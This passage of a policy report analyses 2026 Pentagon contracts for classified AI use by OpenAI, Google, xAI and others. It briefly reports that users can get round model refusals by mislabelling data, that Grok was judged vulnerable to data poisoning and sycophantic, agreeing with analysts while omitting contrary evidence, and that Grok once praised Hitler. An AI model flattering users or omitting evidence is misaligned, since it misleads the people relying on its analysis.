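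The Pentagon's 1 May announcement, which covered OpenAI and seven other companies, did not clear this up. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) asked whether OpenAI's terms as of 1 May were the same as those of 28 February, and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress almost no contract details. In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept that the company's restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement". He listed the three red lines from February and did not mention the March wording. By then, The Intercept had obtained only one contract for OpenAI's classified work, the one dated 27 February.

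No public document confirms that anyone signed the amendment. It probably did enter the contract at some point, since a Pentagon official discussed the added language with Axios as settled and neither side has disowned it. But anyone who relies on the March wording is relying on OpenAI's announcement.

### The three red lines and the contract words behind them

OpenAI lists three red lines, one more than Anthropic. It states them as flat prohibitions, while the corresponding contract wording has conditions.

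| Red line as OpenAI states it | Published contract words | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. March: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | The March wording is not limited to "mass" surveillance, so it could protect a single person, but it covers only intentional use |
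| No directing of autonomous weapons systems | The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where a rule requires human control | No prohibition where no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" | The system will not take over "high-stakes decisions" that need a person's approval under the same authorities | No mention of social credit, and no prohibition where the rules do not require approval |

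The contract's text supports the third red line least. A social credit system scores citizens on their behaviour and rewards or punishes them accordingly. The contract would stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models in such a system only if some existing rule requires a human to approve each decision, or if the surveillance clauses prohibit it.

### OpenAI's case for its deal

OpenAI wrote that its contract had "better guarantees and more responsible safeguards" than any earlier agreement, including Anthropic's original one. It based this claim mostly on enforcement. It said other companies had reduced their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI would run its own safety stack, keep its models in the cloud rather than on weapons themselves, and have security-cleared staff "in the loop".

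Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on military users. If OpenAI can run and update its own filters on a classified network, it may catch violations that Anthropic would have missed. But Anthropic's contract was more strongly worded, because its two prohibitions applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI also compared its deal with Anthropic's existing contract, which the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up.

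OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had been unable to reach the same deal. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) asked why the Pentagon would accept restrictions from one company that it had just rejected from another. Mulligan's LinkedIn post suggests an answer. She wrote that the Pentagon told OpenAI to build its models however it wanted and refuse whatever it wanted, as long as it did not "govern our operational decisions through usage policies". Her account implies that the Pentagon objected to giving suppliers a contractual right to forbid lawful uses. The February text gave OpenAI no clear right of that kind. However, a disputed draft clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" seems inconsistent with her claim that OpenAI could refuse whatever it wanted.

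Altman asked the Pentagon "to offer these same terms to all AI companies", and in its post OpenAI specifically asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. Axios reported on 3 March that he was still pressing for Anthropic to get the same terms. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department would always be willing to negotiate, but that Anthropic had "personal vendettas". It is not known whether the Pentagon made the offer to every company. In her July letter, Warren asked whether the terms were identical for all eight suppliers and whether any had received wording that Anthropic had not.

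OpenAI also opposed the supply chain risk designation and said it had told the government so. At a conference on 4 March, LaRossa said the company was "actually working to have" the designation removed. OpenAI had commercial reasons to take the contract, but it would have had little reason to lobby for the designation's removal if it only wanted its rival gone. The precedent also threatened OpenAI, which might one day refuse a government demand itself.

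### "Safety theater"

In his message to more than 2,000 employees on 27 February, by contrast, Amodei accused Altman of making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic "by undercutting our public support". He also wrote that OpenAI's staff were "sort of a gullible bunch", and that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not donated to Trump. The news site The Information published the message on 4 March.

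In the best-known passage, Amodei wrote that technical safeguards in military applications were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks the information to determine whether a person will review its output before an attack, or whether the records it is analysing belong to Americans. A user may be able to get round a refusal by misdescribing the data. If an analyst gives a model a million phone location records labelled as foreign, the model has no independent way to check the label, and a filter that checks only the prompt may have none either.

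His percentages were impressions unsupported by data, and he acknowledged that the safeguards had some effect. He was also writing before OpenAI published its contract wording, so his charge did not take that text into account. Still, the argument about context is sound, and OpenAI does not address it in any detail in its post. Cleared staff might help, depending on how much of the surrounding work the Pentagon lets them see.

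Amodei wrote that near the end of Anthropic's negotiation, the Pentagon offered to accept its terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", the case that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic refused. This is one party's account, written in anger. Within days, the Pentagon agreed to mention commercially acquired data in the March amendment to OpenAI's contract, in a sentence about the deliberate "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of people. That wording may not cover analysis of a bulk dataset that singles no one out, whereas the phrase Anthropic defended seems to have addressed it directly.

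In his apology of 5 March, Amodei wrote that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was an "out-of-date assessment of the current situation". He did not say which of its claims he no longer held, and he did not mention the argument about technical safeguards.

### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Amodei also warned in his message that Hegseth could "unilaterally" change the Pentagon's policy on human involvement in firing weapons. OpenAI says in its post, however, that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today", so use of its models must meet current standards even if the rules later change. If that is right, OpenAI obtained a protection that an ordinary contract for any lawful use lacks.

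When an X user asked which provision did this, Mulligan responded with the weapons paragraph. The user then asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at the time of signing or at the time of the action. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

The published extracts of OpenAI's contract do not tie it to the law or policy of a particular date. The phrase "as they exist today" appears in OpenAI's questions and answers but not in the extracts, which refer to "applicable law", "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" without a date. The intelligence clause cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times since.

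Howard and Versweyveld argue that American courts would read such references as meaning the law at the time of performance. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). Regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished it. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include future statutes. Parties who want to fix the law at a given date normally include a "freezing clause". The published extracts have none, and experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall seeing one in a government purchasing contract.

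They also argue, less convincingly, that the government could not validly promise to freeze the law. They rely on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a couple lost their free lifetime rail passes after Congress banned such passes. That case shows that a contract cannot preserve something a new law forbids, but OpenAI is worried about rules becoming looser. If the Pentagon relaxed its weapons policy, *Mottley* would not prevent it from keeping a promise to a supplier to follow the stricter old rules, just as it could have kept Anthropic's prohibitions on lawful uses. The *Winstar* banks won their case because a change in the law did not release the government from paying for a broken promise. The Pentagon probably could have agreed to what OpenAI describes, but the published wording does not show that it did.

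OpenAI's best textual evidence is the date on Directive 3000.09. Howard and Versweyveld treat the sentence containing that date as merely describing current policy, but it says that AI in these systems "must" undergo testing, and a court might read this as a duty tied to the 2023 version. That reading would preserve only the testing requirement, because the prohibition on directing autonomous weapons is in the previous sentence, which refers to "Department policy" without a date.

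The unpublished parts of the contract could contain a definition that supports Mulligan, although it would be odd for OpenAI to leave out the clause that would settle the argument. Her account of OpenAI's intent is not evidence of what the Pentagon understood, and the Pentagon has not publicly endorsed her reading. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, suggested to The Intercept that OpenAI either knew its red lines were "fake" or understood its contract differently from its customer. The second explanation seems more likely on this point, given how readily Mulligan explained her reading in public.

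The March amendment offers better protection against a change in the law than the freezing argument does. It prohibits the deliberate monitoring of Americans through purchased data, which the Pentagon has treated as lawful. Government lawyers could argue that the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the whole provision to what the law requires, but the sentence on purchased data would then add very little. OpenAI has published no equivalent sentence for weapons. If Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control over some class of weapon, and no law or regulation imposed one, the published clause would no longer stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct weapons of that class.

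## Google's agreement of April 2026

Google reached the classified network two months after OpenAI, by amending its existing Pentagon contract. Neither side has published the text. The Information reported the deal on 28 April, citing an unnamed source and quoting a few phrases. Google and Pentagon officials then confirmed parts of the story. On this evidence, Google gave the Pentagon the permission that Hegseth had demanded from every supplier. The contract also mentions mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the wording probably creates no obligation.

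### Which terms have support

Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal and that a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its contract. A person familiar with the matter said the deal was signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April. The amended contract is probably the prototype agreement of July 2025, because The Intercept describes the classified-network deals as follow-ups to that work.

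There is less evidence for the terms. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the fullest account of them, but it repeats a report by The Information, which relied on one person. Two outlets had their own sources for the main permission. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed "all lawful use", and the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) cites an official from Emil Michael's office who confirmed that the agreement has "lawful use" language. The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

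| Term | First public source | Other confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Use for "any lawful government purpose" | The Information, as a quotation | A Pentagon official and Axios' source, in slightly different words |
| The two disputed uses "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | The Information, as a quotation | None for the contract text, though Google's public statement is similar |
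| Google cannot control or veto lawful decisions | The Information, as a quotation | None from an official source |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters on request | The Information, as a paraphrase | None from an official source |
| Access through an API | Google's statement | Google itself |

The permission may be slightly wider than the one in Hegseth's memorandum, which concerned "lawful military applications". A "government purpose" could include work the Pentagon does for a civilian department such as Homeland Security. Without the contract's definitions, outsiders cannot tell whether the drafters intended the difference.

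### "Should not" and "shall not"

One sentence of the contract deals with the disputed uses. It names domestic mass surveillance first and then autonomous weapons, expressly including target selection. The parties agree that the system is "not intended for" these uses and "should not" be put to them, and the sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control".

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty. A customer who breaks it has breached the contract, and the supplier can seek a remedy. "Should not" normally records what the parties consider desirable. "Not intended for" is weaker still because it describes the product rather than the customer's conduct, like a warning label on a ladder that it is not meant to serve as a bridge. Such a label mainly protects the manufacturer if something goes wrong.

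Tracking a whole city's residents through purchased phone records would have breached Anthropic's policy. It might also breach OpenAI's March wording, which uses "shall not", if that wording is in force. If the Pentagon used Google's Gemini models for the same work, Google could complain that the Pentagon had departed from a shared understanding, but would struggle to show that it had broken a promise.

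Google's lawyers could answer that the parties "agree" to the sentence, and a court may read "should" as mandatory if the rest of a contract supports that reading. The other reported terms weigh against that reading, because they give Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts see no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon in this language.

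The veto clause appears to stem from the Anthropic dispute, in which Michael accused the company of wanting to approve operations. The clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google may keep some right to object to an illegal one. But the reported wording doesn't give Google access to the government's legal reasoning, and Google can't challenge a decision it doesn't know about.

The contract names surveillance and weapons but does not exclude them from the uses it permits. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, written before Google had commented, described a permission without "carve-outs" for either use, which was wrong about the text but close to right about its effect. A later article, The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, gives a better account. It quotes the contract's sentence on both uses and calls it advisory.

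### Whether oversight can excuse surveillance

The qualifier about human oversight follows both uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and may apply to both. American courts have two conflicting rules of thumb for such sentences. Under one, a closing qualifier applies only to the item just before it. All domestic mass surveillance would then be unacceptable, but autonomous weapons would be unacceptable only without appropriate human oversight. Under the other, a qualifier that follows a simple list applies to every item, so mass surveillance would also be acceptable with appropriate human oversight.

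Journalists have read the sentence both ways. The Next Web's summary applies the oversight condition only to weapons, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), drawing on a BBC report, applies it to surveillance as well. Google's public statement has the same word order as the contract and is just as ambiguous. It also refers to a "private and public sector consensus" against these uses, which describes opinion and is not a promise by either party.

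Under the broader reading, the surveillance half of the sentence would restrict very little, because mass surveillance usually has human overseers. An intelligence office that used a model to rank a city's residents by suspicion would have analysts checking the list, supervisors above them and lawyers approving the programme. A court might prefer the narrower reading for that reason, but the question may never reach a court if the sentence creates no duty.

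The word "appropriate" is also a problem because it echoes the Pentagon's own policy on weapons. For weapons, the Pentagon could therefore probably satisfy the sentence by following its existing rules.

### Safety settings and the API

The agreement reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, the Institute for Law & AI researcher who had welcomed OpenAI's March wording, told Nolan that Google would have to remove a safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. That goes a little further than having to "help", and the extent of Google's obligation is unclear because The Information did not quote the exact verb. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms.

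Google says it provides "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A business that uses Gemini this way normally sends its requests to Google's data centres, where Google can scan them for abuse.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner calls the phrase misleading when a company applies it to classified work. Turner was a research scientist at DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, and resigned after Google signed. He doubts that a commander would send secret mission details to Google in readable form. He guesses that Google installs servers inside a closed military cluster and that the cluster's users send their requests only to those servers. Google would then provide an API without seeing anything sent through it.

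He presents this as a guess, but Google's existing products fit it. According to EconoTimes, Google Cloud said in May 2025 that the Pentagon had cleared its Distributed Cloud and a disconnected appliance for Impact Level 6 work, and that customers could use Gemini there and at the Top Secret tier. The words "including on Google infrastructure" allow for other arrangements. Even so, an API by itself is not evidence of supervision.

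Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence. That seems right about legal force and control of the filters. Google's sentence is broader in one respect, because it applies whether or not another rule requires human control of a weapon, but this adds little because the sentence imposes no duty. Bullock also cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract, and that unpublished clauses might undermine its assurances.

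### What Google asked for in April

Talks about classified work had begun by early March. Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that Google's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, would start on unclassified networks "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". By 16 April, Google and the Pentagon were discussing a contract that would allow all lawful uses. Reuters' *Google, Pentagon discuss classified AI deal, the Information reports* (2026) says that Google had proposed adding language to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human control".

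The final text covers the same two subjects as Google's proposal and has almost the same qualifier, so the loose condition about human oversight seems to have come from Google. The company seems to have lost the prohibition. According to the April report, it wanted language that would prevent the uses, but it got language that discourages them. Nobody has published Google's draft, however, and it may have said "should" from the start.

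Google negotiated under pressure, because OpenAI and xAI had already signed and the government had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. Some Pentagon officials also doubted that Google would stay committed. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March in which people familiar with the talks traced these doubts to 2018, when Google dropped a military contract after staff protests. A former official said that Google employees had added to the worry by signing a court brief in support of Anthropic. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, was among the signers.

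Google could have made a stronger offer, which Turner had set out in a 25-page proposal with two standards. The first would have required a person to exercise appropriate control over each engagement in which a weapon selects and attacks a target, except in defence against incoming munitions. That exception would have covered the missile scenario that soured the Anthropic talks. The second would have barred using AI to turn bulk data into individual profiles of people who were not already identified subjects of an investigation.

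Under the proposal, Google would also ask any customer that insisted on "all lawful use" for the legal memoranda behind its intended uses, and would decline uses that failed Google's standards. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance on weapons. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they never evaluated it.

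The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected these terms, since it had just excluded a supplier for insisting on less. Turner accepts this and says Google could then have refused to sign. His account is one-sided and withholds the content of private conversations, so readers cannot judge how hard anyone else at Google argued. The account does establish that management had a worked-out alternative almost four weeks before it signed.

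### The staff letter and Google's reply

About 250 employees had petitioned Dean in February to stop any deal that crossed the red lines Anthropic was defending. The April letter went further, with hundreds of employees urging Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to refuse all classified work. *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) appeared in Bloomberg just after noon in Washington on 27 April, about four hours before the reported time of signing.

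Counts of the signatures in the first two days range from 560 to more than 600. The signers included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to The Next Web, and a third of all signers asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation. A week later, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand.

The signers argued that Google could guarantee it played no part in harmful uses only if it would "reject any classified workloads". Otherwise, such uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Refusing all classified work avoids the weakness of a written red line, which does little on a network the supplier cannot see. It would also have ruled out much work that few of the signers would object to, such as the translation, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance that Google lists among its government projects. Turner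 signed even though he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit.

The DeepMind researcher, who spoke to Nolan anonymously, worried more about the precedent than about Gemini itself running a weapon. He said current models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but he feared that later, more capable systems would go to the Pentagon on terms that Google would find hard to tighten.

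Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in a memo to staff on 28 April. He wrote that working with governments, including on national security, "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to a Financial Times passage quoted in *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*. He also wrote that Google "proudly" works with the military. The memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, the DeepMind researcher said, and many staff still did not know Google had signed one. Turner learned of the agreement late at night from a group chat.

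### From Project Maven to the new principles

Staff had won a similar fight in 2018, when Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. TechSpot reports that the protest drew more than 4,600 signatures and led to at least 13 resignations. Google chose not to renew the contract. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff have less influence now. Layoffs have weakened them, and Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the social network they had used to organise.

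Google did not leave military work altogether. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Walker told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf" Google Cloud computing. Later that year he ruled out direct work on weapons programmes but said Google wanted more Pentagon contracts, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019). Google's later defence of API access rests on much the same distinction between building something for the military and selling it a general service.

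After Maven, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company removed those pledges on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

Google's old principles might not have stopped the April agreement. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of Gemini, a general model that also writes emails and summarises reports. The word "implementation" in the principles would have been a bigger obstacle, since a general model inside a targeting system is arguably an implementation that facilitates injury. The pledges would at least have given staff and reviewers a published rule to cite against such a use, and Google would have had to explain how it could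 accept any lawful purpose and still keep its pledges.

Hassabis has since said that "nothing's changed about our principles". In the interview that Turner quotes, he said the core of those principles was that benefits must substantially outweigh risks, and added that Google was obliged to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous. Turner objects that a promise to weigh each case is no commitment, because a company can always decide that the benefits are larger this time. Fixed prohibitions have drawbacks too, since a company may draw a line in the wrong place years in advance. But Google removed specific prohibitions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing changed.

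### The drone-swarm contest

Google's internal review can still stop a project. On 11 February, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. It withdrew because of an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", and its spokesperson did not answer questions about the review. News of the withdrawal and of the classified deal came out on the same day, but Google left the contest and signed the deal on different days, contrary to The Next Web's headline.

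In the contest, software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into instructions for the swarm. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, which reprints the Bloomberg story. The organisers chose OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, among others, to compete. Anthropic had also applied during its dispute with the Pentagon, after concluding that its entry did not cross its own red lines. Anthropic was therefore willing to help develop and test the technology even as it held out for a contractual ban on autonomous weapons. Google withdrew from the contest and two months later signed a contract without a binding ban.

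A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to the company's models stops short of developing bespoke ones. The distinction is at least coherent. A company that sells a general model has less control over the result than one that builds a drone controller, which knows what its product is for and shares responsibility for how well it works.

Ethics reviewers need a project to examine. The contest's organisers described the product and its later stages, so reviewers could judge it. With permission to use Gemini for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon could use it to help write software for the same kind of swarm without submitting anything to Google. Google's review therefore limits what the company builds but has little effect on what its customer does with a finished model.

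### After May 2026

On 1 May, the Pentagon named Google as one of its eight classified-network suppliers but did not publish the terms. No later amendment to Google's agreement has become public. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in September included Google's 2025 agreement, under which the company briefs the Pentagon on the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries" and leads seminars on responsible AI. The Intercept was still waiting for Google's classified-network document. It found no counterpart in the Google papers to the blacked-out "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's contract, but without the missing document this is weak evidence about the April terms.

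At the end of August, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move would put more of the military's classified work under contracts like Google's.

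A few employees have resigned. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from the parting words of René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. NeuronFeed reports that Dean left in August, though nobody has confirmed a connection with the deal. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori had been on leave since Google signed. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned over current military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse.

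Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not sufficient for responsible use of AI in classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and its AI principles. If the April agreement incorporates an acceptable-use policy, it may contain a binding limit that no one has yet reported. Google has not said that the agreement incorporates one. The review it described takes place before Google signs a contract, when the Pentagon has not yet decided what to ask the model to do.

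## xAI and the companies that accepted any lawful use without published limits

xAI agreed in February to put its Grok models on the Pentagon's classified networks, shortly before OpenAI and two months before Google. Neither side has published the contract. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with five more companies, whose terms are almost as obscure. With these suppliers, OpenAI and Google, it set about replacing Claude, which took longer than officials had planned.

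### What is known about xAI's agreement

On 23 February a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed a deal, but not its terms, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*. Axios based its account of the terms on its own earlier reporting that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. There is little reason to doubt this, since Hegseth had ordered the same standard for every supplier.

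xAI did not respond to Axios. When an official told Semafor that Grok was already on board, Musk did not immediately respond either, Albergotti reports. Musk did comment on the wider dispute, posting that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization", according to Zeale's *Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*. Neither he nor xAI appears to have named any military use that the company would refuse.

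xAI's agreement could still contain exceptions that nobody has disclosed. Outsiders know about the surveillance and weapons wording in OpenAI's contract because OpenAI published it, and about Google's because someone described it to a reporter. Musk also had less reason than Altman to publicize such wording. He pitched Grok as an alternative to "woke AI", as NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026) recounts, and Hegseth had promised that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke". The xAI papers that The Intercept obtained lack an oversight section like the one in OpenAI's contract, which is a slightly better reason than the lack of disclosure to suspect that xAI asked for little.

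Even before the classified deal, OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their models' ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). xAI could have restored some of them for classified work, but the Pentagon was pressing against such safeguards. A senior official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that military operations need tools without built-in limitations, and that the military is responsible for using them legally.

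### Whether Grok could replace Claude

Defence officials admitted to Axios that replacing Claude would be very difficult. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, they considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude but thought OpenAI's and Google's models were on a par with it.

The Wall Street Journal reported more specific concerns on 27 February. According to passages quoted in a letter from Warren (2026), the National Security Agency had "conducted a classified review" and found security problems in Grok that other models did not have. People who had reviewed Grok for government use thought it more vulnerable to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated data gets into the material a model learns from. For example, a foreign intelligence service might publish hundreds of false reports about a missile unit's location, hoping the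 model would later repeat them to an American analyst.

The General Services Administration also thought Grok too sycophantic, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's report. A sycophantic model tends to agree with its user, which is a serious fault in intelligence work. If an analyst already believes that a building is a weapons store, the model may agree and leave out evidence that it is a clinic. The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety problems and stepped down partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

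Most of these accounts are anonymous and date from February, and AI companies update their models often. By September, Emil Michael was saying that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reports. But Michael had negotiated with these companies and had reportedly held xAI stock, and he praised Grok's speed rather than its accuracy. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* cites Reuters reporting that agencies elsewhere in the government were slow to adopt Grok. The title refers to July 2025, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler.

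### Grok in Maven

The best evidence of how the military uses Grok is a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in a lawsuit about air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of running dozens of gas turbines without permits. In June the Justice Department asked to intervene and have the case dismissed. In support, Stanley stated that the military was already using Grok within Project Maven, according to Dawn's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. Maven analysed drone footage when Google left it in 2018. It is now an AI-assisted targeting programme and had previously used Claude.

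Stanley also stated that Maven had enabled US forces to fire "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in the war on Iran. Several outlets credited this to Grok, including Novara Media in *US Military Used Musk’s Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran* (2026). But his statement was about Maven as a whole, and he gave no dates for Grok's use. The bombing began on 28 February, five days after the news that xAI had signed. If the 96 hours were the opening days of the war, Maven was probably still using Claude. Stanley did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

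Government lawyers called Grok one of three models that could support critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks, according to Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*. The government had a reason to make Grok sound important, because it was arguing that a power cut at xAI's data centre would threaten national security, but a sworn statement is still stronger evidence than an unnamed official's remark. By June, then, the Pentagon was using Grok in a targeting system under a contract with no published limit on targeting.

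### The agreements of 1 May

On the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Armed Forces Press' *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* (2026) reproduces the original release. A few hours later, the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted on X that Oracle had joined, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports. The current version of the release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight. The Pentagon did not list xAI separately because SpaceX had absorbed it in February.

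The Pentagon wrote that it had "entered into agreements" with all eight companies, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract and others were still finalising the details. OpenAI said its part was the agreement it had announced months earlier (Finley and O'Brien, 2026, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies*, Associated Press). The Pentagon did not specify what it was paying or when each model would be available.

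The companies supply different things. Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of open models for multi-step tasks, according to TechSpot. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the cloud computing that models run on. Warren pointed out that Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not publicly released a model by July.

| Company | What it supplies | What the public knows about limits on use |
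|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | xAI's Grok | No published wording |
| OpenAI | The models behind ChatGPT | Extracts that OpenAI published |
| Google | Gemini | Phrases quoted in the press |
| Nvidia | Open models, including Nemotron | No published wording |
| Reflection | Open models | No published wording |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | Mainly cloud computing | No published wording |

When the Pentagon named its newer suppliers, Amazon said it expected to continue its work on military modernisation, Microsoft declined to comment, and Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle did not immediately comment, according to Redmondmag's *Pentagon Expands AI Deals with Microsoft* (2026).

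Open models make a supplier's limits harder to enforce. The developer of an open model releases the model's files, so customers can run and alter it on their own computers. Nvidia or Reflection could still write a prohibition into a licence, but neither could cut off a customer who already had the files. Michael has promoted open models as an "American alternative" to Chinese ones. The Pentagon could also switch to an open model if another company objected to a use. Officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard, according to a New York Times report that Warren quotes.

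### Oversight wording in an unnamed company's contract

At least one of the agreements reportedly requires the Pentagon to use the tools consistently with constitutional rights and civil liberties. A person familiar with it told Finley and O'Brien of the Associated Press that there also "should be human oversight" of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Their article did not name the company, but it compared the wording with assurances that OpenAI had described earlier, which suggests that the company is not OpenAI. It could be Google, whose reported terms also mention oversight, or another supplier.

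The oversight wording is broad, covering missions in general and including semi-autonomous systems, but it is less clear whether it binds the Pentagon. Finley and O'Brien write in one place that the agreement "required" human oversight and in another that there "should" be oversight. Because they were paraphrasing, we can't tell from their report whether the contract creates a duty. The civil-liberties wording seems mandatory, but it probably adds little because the Constitution already binds the Pentagon.

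Human oversight also depends on what overseers are trained to notice. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the military had to train users against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to machines. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in ten minutes might satisfy a clause on human oversight without checking any of them properly. Kahn supported the agreements, partly because users who can compare several models learn where each goes wrong.

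### The move away from Claude

The 180-day order of 5 March gave the Pentagon until about 1 September to remove Anthropic's products. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, which meant the Pentagon had missed its own deadline. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts programmes, users or requests to the models.

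In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, but sources told the BBC that the model had still been in Maven only days before. If they were right, Michael's account of Maven in September was wrong or incomplete. Perhaps most of the targeting work had moved while some users or functions still depended on Claude. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but the Pentagon had an interest in saying that it had stopped using Claude completely, and other press reports in October also described difficulty in removing it. It seems safe to conclude that most of the work had moved by early autumn, but not that Maven had been free of Claude for months.

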